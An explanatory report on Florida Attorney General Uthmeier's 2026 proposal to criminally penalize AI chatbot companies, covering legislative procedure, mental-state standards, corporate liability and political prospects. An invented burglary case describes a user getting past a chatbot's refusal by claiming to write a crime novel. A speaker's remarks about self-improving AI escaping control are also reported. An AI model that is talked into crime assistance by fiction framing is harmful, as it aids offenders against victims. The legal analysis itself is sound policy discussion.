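# Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's proposal for criminal penalties on AI chatbot companies, and what the Legislature has done with it

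## How Florida passes a criminal law and how a company can be convicted

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI chatbots take part in crimes, but he released no bill text. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, he plans to seek legislation in the regular session that starts in March 2027, unless the governor calls a special session sooner. Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentioned no filed bill, though a legislator could still file one before the session.

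### From an idea to a statute

A Florida attorney general can argue for a law and help draft it, but he cannot file it. The Florida Senate's *Glossary* defines the introducer of a bill as either a legislator or a committee that has voted to file it. Uthmeier therefore needs a sponsor, and realistically one in each chamber, because the 40-member Senate and the 120-member House must both pass the bill. A bill can start in either chamber, but if it is filed in only one, it must pass there before the other takes it up, and a regular session lasts only 60 days. Sponsors get around this by having a matching bill, called a companion bill, filed in the other chamber so that committees in both can work at the same time.

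After a bill is filed, the presiding officer refers it to one or more committees that deal with its subject. Each committee can amend the bill, approve it, vote it down or never schedule it. WFSU (2025), the public broadcaster in Tallahassee, reports that only a few bills are discussed at all. For those that are, committee staff write an analysis of the current law, the bill's likely effects and any constitutional problems, and members of the public can usually speak. Committees sometimes rewrite a bill so heavily that it becomes a "committee substitute", which keeps the old number, so the text the chamber votes on in April may differ from what the sponsor filed in winter.

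On the floor, each chamber must give the bill three readings on separate days, unless two-thirds of the members waive the rule. Publishing the bill's title in the chamber's journal is enough for the first reading. Members can amend the bill at the second reading, and they debate it and take the final vote at the third. The bill needs a simple majority to pass, so it fails on a tie. Both chambers must pass identical text, so if the second chamber changes anything, the bill returns to the first. According to the Florida Senate's *How an Idea Becomes a Law*, a bill can go back and forth until the chambers agree, and it can fail at any point.

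The constitution also restricts every law to one subject and matters properly connected to it, which puts some limit on how many complaints about AI a sponsor can address in one bill.

The governor then has seven days to sign or veto the bill, or 15 if the Legislature has adjourned in the meantime. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. A bill that passes in spring 2027 will go to Byron Donalds as governor, since Ron DeSantis leaves office on 5 January, as Focal News reported in *DeSantis Won't Call Special Session on Amendment 3* (2026). A new act takes effect 60 days after the session's final adjournment unless it sets another date. The federal and state constitutions both forbid punishing conduct that was not criminal when it happened, so an act passed in 2027 could not create a new offence for a chatbot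 conversation in 2025.

### The calendar for 2027

The session opens on Tuesday 2 March 2027, according to the Florida Senate's *Calendar*. It can last 60 consecutive days, through 30 April, unless extended by a three-fifths vote of each chamber.

Members can file bills months before a session opens. For the 2026 session, which opened on 13 January, House members could file from 18 August 2025, Florida Politics reported. They had until 21 November to send requests to the House's bill drafters and until 7 January to settle the final drafts. The same spacing before the 2027 session, which opens on 2 March, would put those deadlines at about 8 January and 24 February. This is only a projection from the previous year, and each chamber adopts its own rules at the start of a new two-year term, which began on 17 November 2026. Still, it suggests that the lack of a bill in early December is weak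 evidence that none is coming.

Neither chamber can pass a bill between sessions, but committees can meet, and the Legislature sets aside weeks for them to do so. For the 2026 session, the then Senate president and House speaker scheduled six such weeks between October and December to allow "ample time for committee work" (Albritton and Perez, 2025, *Fall Interim Committee Weeks*). Committees can use these weeks to hear from officials and take up bills already filed, so a bill filed early can clear some of its committees before the session opens, while one filed in late February has to clear them all during the 60-day session. The Senate posted its committee schedule for 2026–2027 on 3 August 2026.

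A special session would be faster but narrower. It lasts at most 20 days unless three-fifths of each chamber extend it. Under *Sessions of the legislature* in the Florida Constitution, a governor who calls a session must state its purpose in a proclamation, known as "the Call". Legislators may then consider only business that falls within it, that the governor adds in a later message, or that two-thirds of each chamber's full membership (27 senators and 80 representatives) agree to admit. The Legislature can also convene itself, but *Special session; convened by Legislature*, in the Florida Statutes, imposes much the same limits.

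So a special session on another topic would not automatically help Uthmeier. The most likely one in late 2026 was on Amendment 3, the property tax cut that voters had approved, but DeSantis said on 2 December that he did not plan to call it (Sutton, 2026, *No special session planned for Amendment 3*). Even if he had, the Legislature could have taken up a bill on chatbots and crime only with his consent or those two supermajorities.

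### What makes an act a crime

Most crimes require an act and an accompanying mental state, which is what the defendant must have known, intended or disregarded. Lawyers commonly sort mental states into four levels, following the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962.

Suppose a man backs his car out of the driveway and crushes a neighbour's bicycle. If he meant to crush it, he acted with purpose. If he only wanted to get to work but saw the bicycle in the mirror and kept going, he acted with knowledge. If he knew the neighbour's children often left bicycles there and backed out without looking, he was reckless, because he was aware of a serious risk and took it anyway. If the possibility never occurred to him, though any careful driver would have checked, he was negligent. The damage is the same in all four cases, but they differ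 in what a prosecutor has to prove about the driver's state of mind and usually in how severe the punishment can be.

Florida never adopted the whole Code, and its statutes use an older mix of terms such as "willfully", "knowingly" and "culpable negligence". But the ladder is still a good guide to how demanding an offence is.

The Legislature can also create crimes that require no mental state. The Supreme Court of Florida (1927) upheld the conviction of a trader whose staff had packed goods for shipment in violation of a law protecting one of the state's natural resources. The trader's own intent did not matter because the staff had acted within their authority and the law prohibited the act regardless of intent.

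The mental state that the offence requires will probably matter more than anything else in a bill based on Uthmeier's plan. Almost no company could be convicted if the state had to prove that it intended its users' crimes, but any company with enough users could be if the offence required only negligence or no fault at all. FOX 35 Orlando reported that it was still unclear which legal standard would apply.

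### Helping with someone else's crime

Florida already punishes people who help criminals. Under *Principal in first degree*, section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" an offence is a principal in the first degree, so a court can convict and punish the helper as if he had committed it himself. Someone must have committed or attempted the crime, but the helper need not have been present. Pumphrey Law Firm's *Criminal Defense Trial Expert's View of "Principal Statute" in Florida* gives the example of a bank robbery in which one robber shoots the teller and the getaway driver is as guilty as the gunman.

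Section 777.011 does not specify a mental state, but in Staten v. State (1988) the Florida Supreme Court required that the helper intend the crime to be committed and do some act to assist it. A shop assistant who sells a kitchen knife to an agitated customer has not aided the stabbing that follows, however careless the sale was. He would have aided it if he had known the plan, wanted it to succeed and picked out the knife.

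This looks like the main obstacle to convicting a chatbot company under existing law. A chatbot may well give a user information that helps with a crime, and that could satisfy the "aids" part. The prosecutor would still need to show that someone inside the company intended the crime, or argue that the law should not require this.

### When the company itself is guilty

Florida courts have long been able to hold a company criminally liable by attributing its staff's acts and intent to it. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Florida's *State Ex Rel. Losey v. Willard* (1951), in which an armoured truck business charged under the state's gambling laws argued that only a human being could break them. The court held that a corporation can be criminally liable, even for an offence that requires a specific intent, unless the only punishment is death or imprisonment. If the judge can choose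 between a fine and prison, the company can normally be convicted.

The gambling statute began with the word "whoever", and the judges saw no sign that legislators meant only natural persons. Section 777.011, the rule on aiding and abetting, also begins with "whoever", so by the same reading it should cover companies.

First-degree murder in Florida carries only death or life imprisonment, so under the rule in *Losey* a company could not be guilty of it. The law is less clear on lesser forms of homicide. In *Losey*, the Supreme Court of Florida described corporations as generally immune from prosecution for offences involving personal violence, but noted that a New Jersey court had allowed a charge of involuntary manslaughter against a railway. The Florida court also held that a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, so it cannot withhold its books and records on the ground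 that they might incriminate it.

Under *State v. Municipal Auto Sales, Inc* (1969), a Florida District Court of Appeal decision, a company can be convicted of an employee's crime if the act fell within the course of the job, furthered the company's business, and was something the company authorised or acquiesced in. Prosecutors alleged that two car salesmen agreed to sell a used Corvair for $1,150, got the buyers to sign a blank contract, and then sent back a copy with $1,547 filled in. The dealership took the down payment and financed the inflated contract through a bank. The trial judge dismissed the charges. The appeal judges, ruling only on the allegations, reinstated them because a company that knowingly keeps the benefits of a fraud has acquiesced in it.

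Four years later, the Florida District Court of Appeal went further in *West Valley Estates, Inc. v. State* (1973). A land company had dredged beyond the limits of its permit. Its president and board had not authorised this and did not know about it, but the vice-president who ran the Florida operation knew the limits and told the contractor to exceed them. The judges upheld the company's conviction because of what he knew and did. He did not need a particular title, only authority to act for the company in the part of its business where the crime took place. The judges still required that the crime be the company's and not just that of a dishonest employee. That was fairly clear here, because the dirt from the river had ended up on the company's land.

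These rulings are fairly favourable to prosecutors, since senior managers' ignorance is no defence. In both cases, however, an employee had knowingly done the wrongful act. Neither case deals with an answer produced by a chatbot, which is not an employee, in a conversation that quite possibly no employee ever saw.

The Legislature can change the attribution rule as well as the mental state, and it has done so for some industries. *Principal responsible for actions of employees*, a provision in the Florida Statutes' chapter on plant pests and nurseries, treats any act or failure of an employee within the scope of the job as the company's own act "in every case", without proof that anyone authorised it or acquiesced. A chatbot bill could use the same rule for employees and go further by also treating the chatbot's output as the company's own act.

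### What a convicted company has to pay

A company can't go to jail, so the usual punishment is a fine. The fireworks chapter of the Florida Statutes is typical. Under its *Penalties* section, a company that breaks the rules faces a fine under section 775.083, and its responsible officers face a fine or jail.

Section 775.083 sets low general caps on fines. They have long been $1,000 for the more serious class of misdemeanour, $5,000 for a third-degree felony, $10,000 for a first- or second-degree felony and $15,000 for a life felony. A court can go higher, up to double the offender's financial gain or double the victim's financial loss, and the Legislature can authorise a larger fine for a particular offence. Under section 775.089, the court must also order restitution, which compensates victims for losses the crime caused directly or indirectly, unless it finds clear and compelling reasons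 not to.

The fixed caps are trivial for a large AI company. The doubling rule and restitution could cost it more, but both depend on a conviction and on how much money a prosecutor can show the crime earned or cost. Uthmeier's plan would add a court-ordered monitorship and even a suspension of the company's activity in Florida, as WUWF reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

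## What Uthmeier proposed in September 2026

Uthmeier announced his plan in Tampa on 8 September 2026, alongside Mark Glass, the commissioner of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement. The Florida Channel has a recording, *Attorney General's Press Conference on Proposed Legislation of Criminal Sanctions* (2026). His office also issued a written statement. MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) summarises it as a proposal to hold companies that own, control or distribute AI chatbots responsible when those systems "participate in criminal activity".

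The speakers raised different problems. Glass talked about criminals who use AI. Investigators were seeing voice cloning, and malware from people with little or no experience of writing it, according to Fox 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). Uthmeier talked about men accused of murder who had consulted ChatGPT, scam calls from prisons, and bad medical advice. A third speaker, the nurse consultant Melissa Sims, described her arrest in January 2025 over a screenshot of a text message that she says was fake. She fought the case for months before it was dismissed. Her complaint that nobody had checked the original message is about police work, and it is hard to see how a law on chatbot companies would have helped her.

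### Charging the company instead of the chatbot

Uthmeier argued that the law has a gap because prosecutors can charge a user who commits a crime but not the software that helped him. He said they can charge the corporation "that designed it, trained it, and collected the subscription" (The Capitolist, *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes*, 2026). He had been moving toward this position since April, when he opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder" (Rinkerman, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, 2026).

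Uthmeier anticipated the objection that the maker of a crowbar isn't prosecuted when a burglar uses it. AI "is not a silent tool", he said, because it "answers the questions, picks the hour, chooses the place". He has a point, since a crowbar can't give a burglar advice. But his argument concerns only the chatbot, which, unlike a dishonest employee, has no guilty mind that a court could attribute to the company. The Legislature would have to look for fault among the people who built and ran the chatbot, or decide to punish the company without finding fault.

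Uthmeier conceded that you "can't lock up a company behind bars" and said his office was looking at executives: "What intentionality was there? How aware were they" (Perry 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). But these questions concerned the investigation already under way, and he did not say whether a new law would require prosecutors to answer them.

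Others had already made the same basic argument. MacCarthy (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* that chatbots cannot bear responsibility because they lack consciousness and independent agency, but that the companies offering them to the public should bear it. He was writing about Meta, after Reuters reported on its internal rules for what its chatbots could say.

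Uthmeier said "This is not a ban on AI" and that he wanted the technology to help people and to help police catch criminals. He complained that big technology companies had enjoyed a "hall pass" for 15 years, Green reports in *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots*.

### Which companies and what penalties

The plan would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime. It also has a test of "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Presumably the test would stop a company from avoiding responsibility by, for example, putting the chatbot in a subsidiary's name while its own engineers run it.

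It is unclear how the two parts fit together. In The Capitolist's account, liability extends to companies that own, control or distribute the system, "including" those with practical control. On that wording, a company that distributes the system could be liable without having practical control of it. But a drafter could just as easily require practical control in every case, which would exempt a company that only sells access.

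State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* has the broadest description of control, which includes making the system available to Florida users. It also describes the companies as those that own, control, distribute "and profit from" the system. If a bill used "and", it would cover only companies that do all four, which would exclude most middlemen. Uthmeier probably meant "or", since the same summary uses "or" elsewhere and so does MLex's.

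Florida legislators have written this sort of definition before. A bill on companion chatbots, published by the Florida Senate, applies to an "operator", meaning anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" such a chatbot to individuals in the state. The definition is broad, but companies can tell from it whether they are covered.

The penalties Uthmeier listed were fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitorship and suspension of business in Florida. He gave no amounts for the fines, which would need a separate scale because the state's general caps are so low. Payments to victims are less new, but these would come from AI companies, which, unlike most burglars, can afford to pay.

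Under a monitorship, a court would appoint an outsider to supervise the company. The monitor might read a chatbot company's safety tests and check that it has fixed the failure that led to its conviction. Uthmeier did not describe the monitor's duties or say how long the monitorship would last.

Suspension is the harshest penalty and the least settled. Fox 13 News reported that it would apply "in some cases" and only after a conviction, and Perry called it a possibility. The Capitolist and State AG Report list the other three penalties but not suspension. Suspension is also hard to reconcile with the promise not to ban AI, since the company's chatbot would be unavailable in Florida for as long as the order lasted. Other businesses that had not been convicted of anything might also find that their products stopped working in the state if they relied on the suspended company's model.

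Uthmeier said the law could extend to social media companies that use AI in ways that result in criminal conduct, but he gave no details. A social network that puts a chatbot in its messaging app would already be covered as a distributor. The extension would therefore matter only if it reached other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose which posts people see, and that would make the law much broader.

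### The separate plan on medical advice

Uthmeier also wants to work with the Florida Board of Medicine, which licenses the state's doctors, to act against chatbots that give medical advice. He said chatbots can make users believe they are getting credible advice from a person, and that his office had found people who followed AI recommendations and were harmed as a result.

Reports differ on what the board would do. Fox 13 News and Perry describe an investigation into the unlawful practice of medicine, while CBS News reports that Uthmeier would work with the board on rules. FOX 35 Orlando reports that the proposal involves exploring whether chatbots could face liability for giving medical advice without a licence. These could all be stages of one effort, but an investigation can begin under existing law, while a new criminal penalty would require a new law.

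The medical advice part of the plan also rests on a different legal theory from the rest. The main proposal covers chatbots that help a user commit a crime. With medical advice, the alleged offence is the advice itself and the user is the victim, so prosecutors would not have to connect the company to anyone else's crime.

Pennsylvania has already tried something similar without a new criminal law. Its State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, on 1 May 2026. The board alleged unlawful practice of medicine and asked a court to stop the company from offering characters that "purport to be health care professionals", according to National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). This complaint is narrower than Uthmeier's, because he also appeared to be worried about chatbots that answer medical questions, such as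 one about a rash, without claiming to be professionals.

### What it means to participate in a crime

Perry reported on the day of the announcement that nobody had drafted the legislation yet. The Capitolist noted that Uthmeier's office did not specify what level of knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. FOX 35 Orlando reported that it was also unclear how they would determine whether a chatbot had "participated" in a crime.

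An invented case shows why these gaps matter. Suppose a man in Ocala wants to burgle a jewellery shop and asks a chatbot how to get in at night. It refuses, so he says he is writing a crime novel about a shop just like that one. The chatbot then suggests the best night of the week, estimates the police response time and explains how the hero might get past the alarm. The man follows the advice and steals $60,000 worth of rings, and detectives later find the chat on his phone.

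Whether the chatbot participated in the burglary depends on the verb, and news accounts of the proposal use several as if they were interchangeable. Green's wording is that chatbots "facilitate or commit" crimes. This chatbot clearly facilitated the burglary because its advice made the job easier, but so did the street map and the alarm manufacturer's online manual. It did not commit the burglary, because the man did that alone. A chatbot that itself sent fraudulent messages to pensioners could more plausibly be said to have committed a crime.

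CBS News and FOX 35 Orlando describe the proposal with the phrase "aid or abet", which under existing Florida law requires the helper to intend the crime. If a bill used the phrase in that sense, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone at the company intended the crime.

MacCarthy's essay proposes a more promising test, under which a company should be liable if its chatbot gives advice that would make a human liable. Suppose the man had asked a friend who used to install alarms. If the friend believed the story about the novel, he would not be liable, and under this test neither would the company. If the man had said he was going to break in on Friday and the friend had helped anyway, both might be liable. The test seems fair, but it would rule out prosecution in many of the cases where a user tricks the chatbot, which may be most of the interesting ones.

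The refused request complicates this, because a friend who had just declined to help with a burglary would be suspicious if the same person brought up a novel a minute later. In a civil complaint over the Florida State University shooting, the victim's widow, Vandana Joshi, makes a similar argument. According to Rinkerman, she alleges that the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning to hurt people. A bill could use the same standard and judge the chatbot's answers by what a sensible person would have understood from the whole conversation.

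Uthmeier said the questions in the university case should at least have raised a red flag for the police. But press accounts of his proposal mention no duty to report users, and a company does not clearly participate in a crime by failing to call the police. If he wants such a duty, a bill would have to create it.

### One burglary under four standards

Assume that the chatbot did participate. Whether its maker is guilty then depends on the mental state that the bill requires.

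Under strict liability, the company is guilty, and the state would not have to prove that anyone there did anything wrong. Having blocked 9,999 of the last 10,000 such requests would not be a defence, though the judge might consider it when setting the fine. A company facing this rule would have good reason to refuse all questions about burglary, including those from real novelists and from shopkeepers who want to know how burglars think. It might also withdraw from Florida.

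Under a negligence standard, the argument would be about what a careful company would have done. Pretending to write fiction is one of the oldest ways to get round a chatbot's refusals, so a company that had never tested for it would have a weak defence, while one that had tested, fixed most of the failures and missed an odd phrasing would have a decent one. Jurors would need some idea of normal precautions, and civil complaints already list some. Joshi's, for instance, includes input and output filters, real-time risk detection, routes to a human reviewer and a pause in releases when hazards turn up. A criminal case would be harder to win than a civil one on the same facts, because the state must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and courts usually expect criminal negligence to be worse than ordinary civil negligence.

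To prove recklessness, the state would need evidence that someone saw the risk and took it anyway. Suppose that three months before the burglary, the company's testers found that the novel trick worked in a third of their attempts. A product manager read their report but released the chatbot without a fix, because the fix annoyed paying writers. Since Florida courts can attribute a manager's state of mind to the business, the company would probably be guilty, though probably not if the report didn't exist.

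This discourages companies from looking for problems, because anything they find can become evidence against them, while a company that doesn't look can say it never knew. A negligence standard avoids this problem, because failing to test can itself be negligent. A recklessness bill could address it by treating deliberate ignorance as awareness, or by protecting companies that promptly fix the problems they find.

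Florida legislators have nevertheless been willing to use recklessness as a standard for chatbots. The title of the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482*, the AI Bill of Rights, refers to liability for "knowing or reckless violations" of certain provisions. But those provisions set out specific duties, which are easier to define than participation in someone else's crime.

Whether knowledge is a stricter requirement than recklessness depends on what the company has to know. Any company with millions of users knows that some of them are criminals and that its chatbot will sometimes help them. If that were enough, the burglary would make the company guilty almost automatically. If the company had to know about this particular man, it would be guilty only in unusual circumstances, such as when an employee had read the chat, understood it and let him carry on. A bill should specify whether a company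 has knowledge when its software flags a conversation as suspicious but no employee reads it.

A federal case that Rinkerman describes suggests a way around this. Two executives in California sold dehumidifiers that they knew could catch fire and failed for at least six months to tell the consumer safety regulator. A judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison in June 2025. Prosecutors had to show that the pair knew about the defect and had a legal duty to report it, but not that they knew whose house would burn. Florida could likewise make it a crime to conceal a known, serious failure in a chatbot's safeguards, without anyone having to decide what "participates" means. Uthmeier has not proposed this, but it would fit his questions about what executives knew.

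The Legislature could set more than one standard, making a negligent failure a misdemeanour and a knowing one a felony. It could reserve suspension for the worst cases.

### The developer, the app maker and the store

So far one company has done everything. Now suppose the burglar used a writing app for novelists, which he got from an online store. The app maker rents its model from a large developer and has relaxed some of the safety settings because crime writers need convincing villains.

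The developer designed and trained the model, so it is covered under any reading. The app maker did neither, but it controls the deployment and some of the safety settings, which should be enough to cover it. The store controls only whether the app is on sale. As a distributor, it would be liable if distribution alone is enough or if practical control includes making a chatbot available to Floridians.

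Strict liability would therefore make all three guilty of the same burglary, including a store whose staff had never seen the chat and could not have changed the answers. This is the strongest reason to require that every defendant had practical control. Under negligence the store would face much less risk, because a careful store would probably check an app's general purpose and respond to complaints, but would not question the chatbot about jewellery shops. The app maker would have to explain whether it had retested the model after changing the settings, and the developer would have to explain why it let customers change them.

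Under a recklessness standard, the outcome depends on whether the developer shared the testers' report. If the developer warned the app maker that relaxed settings would let the novel trick through, and the app maker relaxed them anyway, the app maker knowingly took the risk and the developer has a reasonable defence. If the developer kept the report to itself, it is the one that knowingly took the risk. The app maker then has a reasonable defence, because although it might have been careless, it could hardly have disregarded a risk it had never heard of.

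A knowledge standard would probably most affect the company that can read the chats and link them to an account, which here is likely the app maker. The store would know only if somebody told it, perhaps the police after a second burglary.

Courts have already considered suppliers' liability in civil cases. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando, Anne Conway, let a mother's claims over her 14-year-old son's suicide proceed against Character Technologies and Google. As Rinkerman explains, the judge accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, and that it could have aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing if, as the mother alleged, it knew the product was defective and supplied the computing power behind it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. The ruling decided only whether civil claims could proceed, but it suggests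 that a supplier can't assume it is too far removed from the final product to be liable. However, the aiding claim depended on actual knowledge, which is more than strict liability or negligence would require for a criminal conviction.

The hardest case may be a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. The app maker could then run its own copy and remove the safeguards, and the developer could not repair that copy or switch it off. But the developer did control the design and training, which could be enough to make it liable for the burglary because Uthmeier's test joins its four kinds of control with "or".

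## What has happened to the proposal since September 2026

Uthmeier's proposal had apparently not become a bill by early December 2026. News and web searches on 6 December found no 2027 bill, companion bill, published draft or named sponsor. The Legislature's own bill lists can show a recent filing before reporters cover it.

### The unnamed lawmakers

The main sign of progress is Uthmeier's own remark that he had spoken with several lawmakers who were interested in the issue. The remark comes from a single News Service of Florida story, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026), which a local news site carried in full as *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026). FOX 35 Orlando also mentioned talks with lawmakers, but it based its report on the same service's work, so it does not independently confirm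 them.

The story doesn't name the lawmakers or give their parties or chambers. Those interested in the issue had not necessarily agreed to sponsor a bill, particularly one that nobody had drafted. Uthmeier spoke to them before the November election, so some may no longer be in office.

The election also helps explain the lack of a bill. The Legislature that will meet in March 2027 held its opening meeting on 17 November 2026, less than three weeks before the searches. A sponsor who took office that month would have had little time to choose the mental state the crime would require, define "participates" and find a sponsor in the other chamber.

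That sponsor may have less time than last year's calendar suggests. On 17 November, Democratic representative Gallop Franklin objected to proposed House rules that would set earlier deadlines for filing bills, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). If the House adopted them, a House bill based on Uthmeier's plan faces earlier deadlines than the projected dates of about 8 January and 24 February.

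Franklin also objected to a proposal that would let the House rewrite a bill and pass it on the same day. Under such a rule, the House could change one word of this bill, from "knowingly" to "negligently", which would expose far more companies to conviction, and the public might learn of the change only after the vote.

### A speaker who wants to act on AI

The biggest change since September is in the House, where Sam Garrison, a Republican from Fleming Island, became speaker on 17 November and devoted part of his first speech to AI. He asked members whether AI was their tool or they were its tool. He described systems that improve themselves so fast that people can no longer understand or control them. "This is not science fiction," he told members, and he said many in the technology industry expect it within a year or two.

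*Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reports that the House had left AI rules to the federal government for the previous two years. Garrison's predecessor as speaker, Daniel Perez, preferred that approach, and the AI Bill of Rights stalled in the House under him. A Florida speaker has a lot of control over which bills move, so the change from a speaker who wanted to wait to one who wants to act quickly probably helps Uthmeier more than a few new supporters among ordinary members would.

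Before the speech, in January 2026, Garrison had predicted that, apart from property tax, AI policy would be "probably the biggest area of tension" in that year's session, according to Jax Today's *Rep. Garrison predicts AI debate as legislative session begins* (2026). During the special session in April, Perez signalled that Garrison, his successor, would take up AI if Congress did not, the Miami Herald reported. In the November speech, Garrison urged the House to act, according to Focal News, whose account mentions no plan to wait for Congress first.

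But Garrison talked about developers losing control of very capable systems, whereas Uthmeier wants to punish companies when an ordinary chatbot helps with an ordinary crime, such as the jewellery burglary in Ocala. A law aimed at Garrison's problem might require developers to test their most powerful models and report dangerous results to the state. A company could do all of that and still have a chatbot that can be tricked with the story about the crime novel. A company whose chatbot is very good at refusing to help burglars could also be very careless about a model that writes its own successor.

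The House could act urgently on AI and still pass something unrelated to Uthmeier's plan. Uthmeier's best argument to Garrison may be the "practical control" test, because a company that has lost control of its system would face a difficult question in court about whether it still has practical control. A sensible drafter would make clear that a company can't escape liability by losing control of something it built. In the coverage of his speech, Garrison had not connected his concerns to the criminal proposal.

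### The Senate under Jim Boyd

The new Senate president, Jim Boyd, a Republican from Bradenton, put the cost of living first. "It is imperative that we tackle affordability," he said on 17 November, but Focal News noted that he gave few specifics. *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (Soule, 2026) lists AI among the new leaders' priorities for the next two years, along with affordability, education and environmental preservation.

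That is a weaker signal than Garrison's speech, but Uthmeier needs less from the Senate, which had already passed an AI bill in 2026. He most needs the two chambers to work together, and the outlook for that has improved. *Facing headwinds, Florida GOP leaders prepare for a legislative reset* (Kam, 2026) reported that Garrison and Boyd both offered messages of unity before the election, after two tumultuous years in the Capitol. Friendly leaders can more easily arrange companion bills and settle differences in the last week of a session. But good relations don't remove those differences, and unity is easy to promise before budget negotiations begin.

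The budget will take up much of legislators' attention. Amendment 3 raises the homestead exemption, the part of a home's value that owners can shield from property tax, from $50,000 to $150,000 in 2027 and to $250,000 in 2028. Focal News put the loss to local governments at an estimated $12 billion. Garrison called it "the biggest fiscal challenge Florida has faced in a generation". With no special session planned, much of this work will presumably fall to the 60-day regular session. A chatbot bill, though it needs little money, will have to compete with that work and other bills for time in committee and on the floor.

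### Seventy Republicans in the House

Democrats hold 50 of the 120 House seats, their largest caucus in decades. A bill needs 61 votes if every member votes, so if Republicans hold the other 70 seats, it could pass without any Democratic votes even if nine Republicans opposed it.

A margin of nine is not huge on an issue that has already divided Republicans, including DeSantis and Perez, who fought over AI in 2026. A criminal penalty could lose some Republicans who dislike new burdens on business, but it could also win Democrats who want tougher rules for technology companies. Reports of the opening meeting included no announced position on the proposal from either party's House caucus.

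The Republicans' 70 House seats are too few whenever Florida's constitution requires more than a simple majority. Extending the regular session takes 72 House votes, and overriding a veto or waiving the rule on separate readings takes 80 if all members vote.

This gives Democrats some influence over a bill that runs late, as controversial bills often do. Their House leader, Christine Hunschofsky of Parkland, said her caucus was ready to "find common ground" but warned that it would speak up if the majority shut it out. If Uthmeier's unnamed lawmakers are all Republicans, it would make sense for him to seek a Democratic co-sponsor too.

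### Which committees would probably hear a bill

In a memo to members on 5 November, before he took office, Garrison created two standing committees and revived a third, which deals with public corruption (Sexton, 2026, *Incoming Florida House speaker recreates committee to eye public corruption*). He named the House's committee chairs on 9 November (Sexton, 2026, *Speaker Designate Sam Garrison names committee chairs*). The committees he presented to the House on 17 November include the Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee, which will examine AI and other emerging technologies and oversee the state's own technology services.

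The technology committee is an obvious choice to consider a House bill based on Uthmeier's plan first. It could also invite him to explain the plan before anyone files a bill. But the speaker decides where each bill goes, and a bill that creates a crime would normally also go to a panel that handles criminal law. Last term, that was a criminal justice subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee.

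The choice of committee could change the bill. A technology committee would probably focus on who controls a model, and whether an app store or a developer that publishes its model for download should be liable. Members who deal with criminal law will want to know what the prosecutor has to prove. A bill that went only to a technology committee could reach the floor with chatbots carefully defined but the elements of the crime left vague.

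The Florida Senate sent a recent bill on companion chatbots, *SB 1344* (2026), to Commerce and Tourism, then the Appropriations Committee on Criminal and Civil Justice, then Rules. The bill treated violations as deceptive and unfair trade practices, a matter of consumer law, which probably explains why a commerce committee came first. A criminal bill would more naturally start in the Senate's Criminal Justice Committee, possibly followed by Commerce and Tourism. An appropriations committee would probably still have to review it, because the prosecutions and the state's side of any monitorship would need funding.

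SB 1344 also shows that a committee referral is weak evidence that a bill will advance. Its sponsor filed it on 7 January 2026, six days before the session opened, and the Senate referred it to the three committees on 16 January. It died in the first committee on 13 March, although the Senate was friendlier to AI regulation than the House that year.

A bill backed by the attorney general would have a better chance of a hearing than most. But if its sponsor waits until late February 2027, it would probably need support from the leaders of both chambers, and no objection from the chair of its first committee in either chamber, to get through perhaps three committees in each.

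### Whether a special session could come first

Uthmeier left open the possibility of a special session, and for a while the timing looked promising. In the spring of 2026, after the House declined to act on AI, an unnamed Republican operative suggested that DeSantis could wait until November, when Perez would no longer be speaker, and then call another special session on it. "I'd be very surprised if he gave up," the operative told The Daily Signal for its article *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*.

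That gave DeSantis seven weeks, from Garrison's first day as speaker on 17 November to his own departure on 5 January. No call for a session on AI appears in coverage up to early December. The operative was also talking about DeSantis's own bill, so a session on AI might not have covered criminal penalties unless DeSantis had worded its purpose broadly.

Legislators had been expecting a session on Amendment 3, and both new leaders had concerns about it, according to Soule. DeSantis did not plan to call that session, so whether AI could be added to it matters little in practice. If he changed his mind, he could put AI on the agenda himself. Without his help, at least ten House Democrats would have to join a united Republican caucus to admit a chatbot bill. They seem to have little reason to do so for a bill that has no text, during an argument about $12 billion.

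After 5 January, the new governor will decide whether to call a session. He would have little reason to hurry, since the regular session opens eight weeks later.

### A new governor and probably the same attorney general

Republican Byron Donalds won the governorship in November with 50 percent of the vote to Democrat David Jolly's 48.7 percent, according to *Byron Donalds’ Florida Transition Team Picks Ahead of Governor Inauguration* (Commander, 2026).

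The agenda he gave Newsweek in early December is to make Florida more affordable, invest in young people, and keep the state a leader in "common-sense governance and economic opportunity". It does not mention AI, and inferring a position on chatbots from it would be guesswork. His position on criminal penalties was still unclear as of 6 December. If he vetoed the bill, 70 House Republicans could not override him on their own when every member votes.

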